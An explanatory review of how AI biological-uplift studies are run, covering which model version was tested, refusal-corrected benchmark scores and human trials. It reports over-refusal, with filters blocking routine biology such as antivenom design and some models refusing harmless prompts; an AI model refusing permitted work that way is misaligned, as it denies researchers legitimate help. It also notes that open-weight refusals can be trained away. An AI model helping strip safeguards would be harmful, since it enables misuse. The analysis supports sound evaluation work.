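# Safeguarded products, helpful-only models and the open-weight lag in evidence on AI biological uplift

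## What an uplift study tests, and the versions in which a model exists

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about laboratory biology. Most of that knowledge serves medicine and basic research, but some of it would also help a person who wanted to grow or alter a dangerous virus. Over the past few years, AI companies, academic groups and government institutes have tried to measure how much the models help. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with an AI model than they do without one, usually using the internet alone.

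The results are hard to compare because a model's name does not settle what a researcher tested. Suppose two groups had put virology questions to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in late August 2026. The group using the public product would have got its answers mostly from Opus 5, a less capable model, because a filter diverted such questions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The other group, working inside the company with the filter off, would have got its answers from Fable 5 itself. Both could honestly publish their results as a score for Fable 5.

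### Uplift and its control group

An uplift study compares people who have the model with a control group who attempt the same task without it. If a share *p*₁ of the first group and a share *p*₀ of the control group succeed, uplift is either the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀. The ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does. If a quarter of the controls succeed, no model can raise success more than fourfold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found this problem in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. The company had set a danger threshold of five times a 25% baseline. That is 125%, which is possible only if the scale runs past 100, and Anthropic had not published the scale.

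What the control group may use also matters. Search engines now show AI-written summaries by default, so an "internet only" condition has to be enforced. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 76 novices the internet and 77 others the internet plus AI models from three companies. For the control group, they blocked AI tools, including search summaries, on both the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. Four of the 76 control participants still reported some use of AI.

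Much of the published evidence has no control group. The most common kind is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, on which researchers compare the model's score with that of human experts. Ho and Berg reviewed the companies' documents in mid-2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can repeat them on the next model. But they test the model without a person using it, so strictly speaking they do not measure uplift.

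In expert red teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and then rate how much it helped. The scale in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The comparison with the internet rests only on the expert's judgement, and experts disagree. Two of the chemists on Anthropic's panel rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

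Human trials come closest to the definition of uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how often each group succeeds, sometimes at writing a plan and occasionally at real laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial and found no significant difference between the groups in how many novices finished the core tasks. Such trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues tested the models available in summer 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer ones.

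### The layers between the weights and the user

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. These hold whatever the model learned in training, including the dangerous parts. A company can put several safeguards between that file and a person typing into a chat window.

Refusal training is further training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to any copy of them. As *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, explains, this training changes behaviour more than knowledge, so a model that declines to explain something may still contain the information.

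The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company places before the user's words in every conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its consumer app, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A researcher who uses the same model through the programming interface and writes her own system prompt tests it without those instructions.

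Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block some of them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It knew this would frustrate students and doctors, but preferred that to delaying the model while it built a more precise filter. On 7 August 2026 it announced a retrained classifier, which diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits. Someone testing the public product on everyday biology in July and again in September would have found that it behaved quite differently, though the company described no change to the underlying model.

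Account checks govern who may query a model, and an ordinary account requires little checking. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation seeking looser biology restrictions to prove its identity and affiliation, show a research purpose that fits its institutional mission, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Of these safeguards, only refusal training is in the model's weights. The system prompt, the classifiers and the account checks run on the company's computers, so they don't apply when someone runs their own copy of the weights.

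### The versions

Removing a model's safeguards step by step produces the versions used in biology studies, roughly in order of how freely they answer.

The deployed product is the model as the public uses it, with every safeguard active. This is the right version to test if the question is whether a company's product is safe to offer, but the answer becomes outdated whenever the company adjusts a filter.

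The next version is the refusal-trained model with its classifiers off. Hong and colleagues used something like this in their study, where novices worked with commercial models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had no safety classifiers running. The models presumably kept their refusal training, so participants may still have encountered some refusals.

A trusted-access version goes to vetted users with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos, one such version, is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable. OpenAI offers vetted institutions "a less restricted version of our services", according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. A score from such a version is hard to interpret without knowing which topics are less restricted and by how much. Such a version might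 even refuse more than a commercial model with its classifiers off.

A helpful-only model has not had harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Companies test with such models so that refusals do not hide capability. Anthropic used one for much of its biology work on Mythos 5.1 because refusals tended to lower the results of red teaming, human trials and its automated tests on known biological weapons. That model was also an earlier snapshot, a copy saved during training, so it differed from the released model in two ways, and a reader cannot tell from a score alone how much each difference affected it.

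A helpful-only model's results can vary with elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training used to draw out its best performance. Anthropic's red teamers generally had a helpful-only snapshot with web search, research tools and extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Without these, the same model would probably look much weaker, so a helpful-only model with tools and strong elicitation counts as a separate version.

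The last version is an open-weight model that a user has altered. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it and change it. As released, such a model may well refuse harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refused harmful requests or steered away from them 88.9% of the time at release, averaged over several categories of harm. But someone who downloads Beam can train it further to weaken the refusals or add specialist knowledge, and no company sees what they ask it.

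This version doesn't quite fit the list, because it answers more freely than any commercial product but is usually less capable than the best closed models, whose weights stay with the company. A helpful-only Claude and an altered Beam both lack refusals, but they have little else in common.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark that comes up constantly in this literature. SecureBio, a group that works on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety released it in April 2025. It has 322 questions on practical virology, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

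SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a careful process for writing and selecting the questions. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them double-blind, and the test's makers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. They also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material they judged too hazardous.

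For a human baseline, virologists answered questions in the areas they had named as their specialities and averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's explanation for this low score is that each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, and individuals were worse at finding that consensus than expected. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had each answered.

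By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. Differences of a few points between recent models mean very little. When Anthropic updated its test software, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. A model that cannot read images can attempt only the 101 text questions, so its score is not comparable with the others.

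AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) treats a high VCT score as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, whether it is used for good or harm. SecureBio is more cautious, noting that the VCT covers standard methods that laboratories use every day and does not measure hazard as such. Ho and Berg's reading seems safer. They rate the VCT well above the other common biology benchmarks, but they consider a high score on any of these tests ambiguous, because troubleshooting on paper leaves out so much of what happens in a laboratory. They would still take a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk.

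### Two inferences

Arguments from these studies to public danger lean on two inferences.

If the product tested in a study refused some of the questions, the result may understate what the underlying model can do. This effect is fairly easy to estimate on a benchmark. A model that can correctly answer 60 questions in 100, but refuses half of them at random, will score about 30 if the graders count a refusal as a wrong answer. The effect is harder to predict in a human trial, because people rephrase the question, give up or go back to the search engine.

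The other inference goes from a closed model to later open ones. Open-weight models tend to reach the general capability of the best closed models some months later, so what a closed model can do now, behind classifiers and account checks, may later be available to anyone without those safeguards. This inference holds only if the open model catches up in biology as well as in general ability, its refusals can be removed without damaging its skill, and somebody can turn that skill into a result.

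Anthropic relies on the inference about refusals whenever it substitutes a helpful-only model for the finished one, and few people dispute that inference. Ho and Berg describe sceptics who doubt that the hidden capability matters much, because they see the real obstacles as hands-on skill, which no text conveys, and access to an equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think the point about hands-on skill is somewhat overstated. Hong and colleagues found that novices struggled to get accurate, task-specific help even with the classifiers off, though they caution against reading their trial as a worst case. The policy explainer presents the inference about open weights as its main concern and puts the open-weight lag at roughly three months. It also describes an experiment that gives reason to doubt this inference, in which researchers filtered documents on biological risk out of the training data.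 The resulting models scored near chance on questions about such risks but kept their general abilities. An open-weight developer who did the same could match a closed model on most tasks but not on those involving biological risk. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, and they had 6.9 billion parameters, against Beam's 501 billion.

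## Establishing which version was tested and correcting for refusals

Most reports contain a sentence that shows which version the researchers tested, but it is often far from the headline result.

### Six questions to put to a report

1. Which snapshot did the researchers test? Outside testers often receive a copy that the company saved before release. The public's version may know more, and it may refuse more or less.
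2. Were the safety classifiers on? Someone who pays for ordinary access gets the company's filters along with the model. Testers whom the company invites may have them switched off.
3. Did the model have refusal training? Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove it, and even helpful-only models occasionally refuse.
4. Which tools did the model have, and how long could it think? Anthropic's scores on one test of laboratory protocols changed between two system cards because the company had removed the models' access to the outside network.
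5. When did the researchers run the test? Companies adjust their filters after release and keep the model's name.
6. How did they score refusals? They can count a refusal as a wrong answer, leave it out of the average, or give credit for whatever useful content it contains. The choice can move a score by ten points.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, answers nearly all of these. SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints (snapshots of the model) from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter on both. The checkpoints still declined many requests, so refusal training evidently remained. For the question-and-answer tests, SecureBio used the later checkpoint at a very high thinking setting and ran each test at least ten times. It also listed the tools for the longer tasks and gave a refusal rate for nearly every test. The only gap, an important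 one, is in its account of how it scored refusals on one benchmark.

Once a reader has the answers, the next step is to match the version to the question it can settle.

| Version tested | Question it answers | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed product | Public risk today: what can an ordinary user get from the model? | What the same user could get if a filter failed or the company loosened it |
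| Refusal-trained model, classifiers off | Risk if the company's filters fail but the model's own refusals hold | What the model knows about the topics it still refuses |
| Trusted-access version | Risk from a vetted user, or from someone who gets into a vetted user's account | How the result would change if the company opened other topics |
| Helpful-only model with good tools | Risk if every safeguard fails, or if someone steals the weights | How likely such a failure is |
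| Open-weight model as released | Risk from people who download the model and run it unchanged | What they could get after altering it |
| Open-weight model after further training | Risk after open release | When an open model will match today's best closed ones |

People often mistakenly use a result from one row to answer the question in another, for instance by treating a high score for a helpful-only model as evidence of what the public can get.

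### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a single system card. Fable 5.1 is the public product and Mythos 5.1 is the trusted-access version, but their weights are identical. A real difference between their scores must therefore come from the safeguards or from how testers ran the test.

On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

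A product may also send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical answers, it left the classifiers on and let Claude Opus 5 respond whenever they blocked a request. The published score for Fable 5.1 is therefore partly a score for Opus 5. If Fable's classifier passed every question on the Virology Capabilities Test to Opus 5, and Opus 5 answered them all, the score reported for Fable 5.1 would be Opus 5's 55%.

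It is harder to establish what Mythos 5.1 is. Anthropic writes, when explaining which version it chose for which test, that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". But the summary of the same document describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards, rather than none. Anthropic also used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of the biology scores because Mythos 5.1 refused.

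"No safeguards" probably means that Mythos 5.1 had no classifiers but kept its refusal training. A model with no safeguards at all would not refuse so often that its maker had to replace it for testing. Its response to malicious coding requests is consistent with this, since it refused them about as often as other recent Claude models did.

The system card is also inconsistent about which snapshot Anthropic tested. Its overview of the risk evaluations states that all of them were run on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but a passage two pages later attributes "several" of the scores to the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The later passage is probably accurate, because it names the affected tests and gives a reason, but it doesn't list which scores came from the helpful-only snapshot. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the affected tests, so the 58% reported for Mythos 5.1 could have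 come from either snapshot, which matters when comparing it with another company's figure.

Anthropic did use the final version for its automated tests on novel weapons. Those tests involve designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells will package properly. These computational tasks contain no overtly harmful requests, so refusals were presumably less of a problem.

The company also gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training, so the evaluators' reports on "Mythos 5.1" need the same check.

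Anthropic kept the arrangement when it released version 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new system card about an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model. One of the scenarios involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

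The name "Claude Mythos 5.2" alone doesn't identify the version those teams used, because in September "Mythos 5.1" referred to both a finished model and a helpful-only snapshot. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and the way the model used tools, not necessarily to the model itself. Better software around the same weights might therefore have produced better reports.

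### How much products differ, and how quickly they change

Refusal rates vary so much between products that a test of one is weak evidence about another. The best evidence comes from BioTIER, a benchmark that SecureBio built to measure refusals separately from knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts, all written by specialists with doctorates. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to discuss with any general user. Another 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but could also do harm, which a model should refuse to discuss with the public but could discuss with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to what a model should refuse.

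Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models from ten developers ten times, as a single message with no tools. On the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Refusal rates also varied widely among Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, so a study that identifies its model only as "Claude" leaves the refusal rate unclear.

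Claude Sonnet 4.6's high refusal rate extended to harmless prompts. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered over 98%. The harmless prompts it refused were mainly those close to the boundary with harmful ones, and it refused few ordinary biology prompts.

Marshall and colleagues then ran four of the models again on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first round, with identical prompts and grading.

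| Model | Refused in May 2026 | Refused on 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Three of the four had changed substantially under the same name, and not all in the same direction. The cause is fairly clear for Gemini, because the filter that Google runs around the model produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the rise in Gemini's refusal rate as almost 30%, meaning percentage points, and the number of refusals grew by about three-fifths. Gemini's answers to harmless prompts hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only ordinary biology questions would have missed the new filter.

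The name GPT-5.5 covered three different versions in tests between April and July. In April SecureBio tested a checkpoint with the filter off, and in May and July its researchers tested two public products with clearly different refusal rates. In the April assessment, the checkpoint refused fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than the earlier GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.4's figure included the effect of its classifiers, so SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion from the comparison about how the finished GPT-5.5 would behave.

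Refusals matter even more when a model works as an agent, using tools and files over many steps, because one refusal can end the whole task. If an agent had a 5% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, and refusals were independent, it would finish only about 36% of the time.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents 107 biology tasks. Of these, 61 were routine, legitimate tasks adapted from published research, and 46 were "red-team" tasks invented for the study, each with a hazard that only careful analysis reveals. The study tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

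Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words like "pathogen", which appeared in routine tasks. One such task asks for small proteins that bind a snake toxin, which an antivenom developer might want, and the word "toxin" could be enough to trigger a block. Combinations that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if a single crude trigger caused both kinds of refusal.

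In most combinations, the company's filter accounted for most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Both percentages are shares of all attempts, so the 4% understates how often the model refused the tasks it received. Only 60% of tasks reached it, and it declined nearly 7% of those (4 out of 60). The gap between the two rates was larger when Wintermute and colleagues asked the agent to judge whether a task should go ahead, without doing it. The filter again blocked 40%, and GPT-5.5 rejected another 20% of all tasks, which is a third of those that reached it.

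Wintermute and colleagues made 5,136 runs, and 509 of them, about a tenth, produced no usable verdict. They counted these as not blocked, so their refusal rates are slightly lower than they would be if calculated from the usable runs alone.

Even an accurate refusal rate may be a poor way to rank models, because two models with the same rate could be refusing for different reasons. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of 19 leading models, addresses this with prompts in matched groups of three that share a task and differ only in the biological target and its level of risk. A model that refuses the dangerous prompt but answers the harmless one is responding to the risk, while one that refuses all three may be reacting only to the wording.

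### The arithmetic of refusals

A refusal rate and an accuracy can be combined in a simple formula. Let *r* be the share of questions a model refuses, *a* its accuracy on the questions it answers, and *p* the average credit it gets on the ones it refuses. Its raw score *S* over the whole test is then

*S* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rp*

Graders usually score a refusal as zero, so *p* = 0 and the raw score is (1 − *r*)*a*. When a filter sends blocked questions to another model, as with Fable 5.1, *r* is the share of questions diverted and *p* is the other model's accuracy on them.

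What a risk assessor wants is the score the model would have got if it had answered everything. Call this *C*, and let *b* be the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it refused. Then

*C* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

Nobody observes *b*, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. With *p* = 0, this gives

*S* ≤ *C* ≤ *S* + *r*

The model's capability lies between its raw score and its raw score plus its refusal rate. That range is five points wide if the model refuses 5% of a test, but fifty points wide if it refuses half, which is too wide to be a useful estimate.

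If we assume that *b* = *a*, meaning that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, the range narrows to a single number, *a*. This is the refusal-corrected score, and it equals the raw score divided by 1 − *r*. A model with a raw score of 30% that refused half the questions has a corrected score of 60%, but the data alone are consistent with anything from 30% to 80%.

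### A worked example from World Class Biology

World Class Biology is a SecureBio test of 96 questions about rare, specialised knowledge. Models answer in free text, and a grader checks the answers for points they must include and errors they must avoid. In its GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, and 53.2% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Taken at face value, these scores make the newer model ten points worse.

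But GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, or roughly 15 of the 96. Counting refusals as failures, it scored about 0.84 × 63.2 = 53.1% on the whole test, nearly the same as the checkpoint's 53.2%.

SecureBio doesn't specify whether the 53.2% is raw or corrected, so that comparison may not be fair. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions. If 53.2% is raw, the corrected score is 53.2 ÷ 0.951 = 55.9%. If 53.2% is corrected, the raw score is 53.2 × 0.951 = 50.6%.

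SecureBio's ranking makes it more likely that the printed score is raw. It places the checkpoint second among all the leading models SecureBio has tested. Three models have higher corrected scores, which would put the checkpoint fourth, but on raw scores only GPT-5.2 Pro is close to it or ahead. SecureBio must therefore have ranked the models by raw score, and it would be natural to print the same score, although it could have printed a corrected score next to a raw ranking.

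The table works out both cases, treating refusals as worth nothing.

| Model | Refused | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Range for capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 53.1% | 63.2% | 53.1–69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 48.0% | 57.2% | 48.0–64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 47.2% | 56.2% | 47.2–63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint, if 53.2% is raw | 4.9% | 53.2% | 55.9% | 53.2–58.1% |
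| GPT-5.5 checkpoint, if 53.2% is corrected | 4.9% | 50.6% | 53.2% | 50.6–55.5% |

The ranges overlap, so the figures don't prove that any of these models is more capable than another. On the more likely reading, the checkpoint's true capability is 55.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro would match that if it got about 18% of its refused questions right, since 53.1 + 16 × 0.18 is about 55.9. SecureBio gives a margin of 3.8 points either way on GPT-5.2 Pro's score, and at the bottom of that margin it would need to get about 38% right. A model that gets 63% of the other questions right would probably get 18% of these right, and quite possibly 38%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore probably more capable than the checkpoint, but by less than the headline ten points.

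The implications for risk depend on which row of the first table is being considered. The raw scores are the better measure of what a user could get out of these versions, and they are about equal. The corrected scores are better for estimating what someone could get with the safeguards removed, and on those the older model looks stronger. Part of the difference in refusals might also come from the content filter rather than the models, because OpenAI had switched it off for the checkpoint.

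### Where the correction misleads

Dividing by 1 − *r* works well if a model refuses at random. But models refuse questions that look dangerous, which tend to be about particular organisms and methods, and there is no reason to expect a model to be as accurate on those questions as on the ones it answers.

The corrected score could be too high or too low. It would be too high if the refused questions are harder than the rest, which they may be because dangerous topics are more specialised and some developers remove such material from the training data. But a model may also recognise a question as dangerous because it knows the subject well, and then the corrected score would be too low. If Wintermute and colleagues are right that filters mostly react to vocabulary, filter blocks might have little to do with difficulty, and the correction would be more trustworthy for them than for refusals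 by the model itself. This is a guess, and a reader can't check it without results on the same questions from a version that doesn't refuse.

There is good evidence that refusals cluster by topic. Marshall and colleagues found that, among the four models that refused most on BioTIER, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts the models wrongly answered. They also found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other companies' models do. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore have answered quite different sets of questions.

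The problem gets worse as the refusal rate goes up. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with a few especially worrying viruses, SecureBio reports that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% with almost no refusals. Only two models had higher corrected scores: GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%. If a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 80% of the rest right, its corrected score is 80%, its raw score is 8%, and its capability could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. SecureBio's charts fade the points for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test and add a warning sign above 90%. Opus 4's higher score shows only that it did well on the few questions it answered. A fairer comparison would score the checkpoint on those same questions.

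Repeated runs create a subtler distortion. Models often refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, and researchers may pool all the answered attempts. Imagine a test with two questions and ten attempts at each. The model answers the easy question correctly every time, and it answers the hard one once and gets it wrong. Pooling gives 10 correct answers out of 11, or 91%. Scoring each question separately and averaging the two scores gives 50%. The pooled figure is higher because the hard question supplies only one of the 11 answers. A report that gives corrected scores should specify which method it used.

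Some refusals contain useful information, contrary to what all of this assumes. In ABLE, a SecureBio test, agents use specialised biological AI tools to work through stages of designing a protein. The checkpoint refused many of these tasks and then carried on. In one case it declined to recommend a design tool for the stated purpose, but in the same reply named several tools that the answer key accepted. In others it announced a refusal, proposed a safer alternative, and researched that alternative so thoroughly that the result met many of the original criteria.

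The formula can reveal when refused runs have earned points, without anyone reading the transcripts. Accuracy on the answered runs can't exceed 100%, so those runs can contribute at most 1 − *r* to the raw score, and anything above that must have come from refusals. An agent that refuses in 70% of its runs and scores 40% has earned at least 10 percentage points in runs counted as refusals. SecureBio found raw scores above the non-refusal rate on several ABLE tasks. On one of them, the checkpoint made a refusal statement in every run, so its whole score came from runs counted as refusals and no refusal-corrected score could be calculated.

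For ABLE, the correction excludes every run that contains a refusal statement, whatever comes after it. Here that discards evidence of what the model can do. It also makes the model look safer than it is, because the refusal rate includes replies that gave the user much of the answer. SecureBio saw the same thing on one task in ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. The checkpoint fully or partly refused 23% of the attempts but typically submitted a partially correct answer anyway.

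In BioTIER, by contrast, a jury of three AI models judges whether the reply contains the specific information the user asked for. If it does, the reply counts as an answer, even if it includes warnings or completes only part of the request. If it offers only general background, it counts as a refusal, however friendly the tone. Reflection AI applied much the same definition in its November 2026 report on Beam, which scored 64.6% on the prompts it should refuse. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then supplies the information would be a refusal on ABLE and an answer on BioTIER, so a refusal rate from one can't be used to correct a score from the other.

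Testing a helpful-only model, as Anthropic does, removes most of the unknown *b*, but the result then also reflects the other differences between that model and the released one. When a company publishes only the refusing version, the most useful report would give the raw score, the refusal rate and the corrected score side by side, with the rule for what counted as a refusal. SecureBio does most of this for ABC-Bench, charting results with refusals counted as zero next to results with refusals excluded.

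## What the human trials measured

Researchers can calculate a benchmark score that corrects for refusals because every refusal belongs to a particular question. The final success rates in a human trial don't show how much a refusal hindered the participant who met it. But readers can judge whether safeguards could have produced the result from the version of the model participants used, the task they attempted and how they failed.

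### Planning on paper in 2024

Two early trials, both published at the start of 2024, asked people to plan an attack without doing any laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND, an American policy research institute, had teams of researchers play the attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The teams with a model wrote slightly less viable plans than the others, according to the news site DailyAI, and no team wrote a workable one.

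Safeguards could explain part of this. Refusals, along with inaccurate and vague answers, were a common reason the models were of so little use, so at least some of the teams evidently had models with refusal training. A version without it might have helped more. However, Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. With that much variation between teams, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect with either version.

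OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. A news summary, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, describes the design. OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only web search, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version with limited safeguards, while the students apparently used the ordinary version.

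According to the results quoted in the post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only about 25 people in each group.

The experts may have gained more because their version refused less, or because they knew more biology, which may have helped them ask better questions and spot bad answers. The design can't separate the two explanations. Refusals are unlikely to have held the experts back much, but they may well have held back the students.

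### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for the research group Active Site in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It was the largest of its kind when they published it. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and included irrelevant items in the list of available materials.

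The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together serve as a proxy for making a virus from its known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Task | Success rate with AI ÷ success rate without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
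| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The result closest to a clear benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

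The main comparison rests on only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they actually saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with AI.

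After the trial ended, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling, though the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. The trial is decent evidence that AI did not have a very large effect in mid-2025, but the effect could still have been large enough to be useful.

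#### Could refusals have hidden a larger benefit?

With the classifiers off, any refusals must have come from the models' own training, which Hong and colleagues don't mention removing.

Refusals were probably rare, because the virus was a type that does not cause disease, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the other tasks required ordinary skills that biology students learn. Participants could also switch freely between models from three companies, so a refusal from one model would not necessarily have stopped them.

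The pattern of results also suggests that refusals were not the problem. If they had been, the AI group should have done worst at producing a virus, the task a model is most likely to refuse to help with. It did better than the internet group at that task, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did worse only at assembling DNA, which Hong and colleagues attribute to errors by the models, which often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

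The users may also have been part of the problem. Every participant had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photo of cells that are growing poorly is an obvious thing to ask about. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

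So a helpful-only version of the same models would probably have produced much the same result. Setting harmless tasks is one way to keep refusals out of a measurement, and it seems to have worked here. But the trial therefore provides little evidence about what the safeguards would do if someone attempted the same steps with a dangerous virus.

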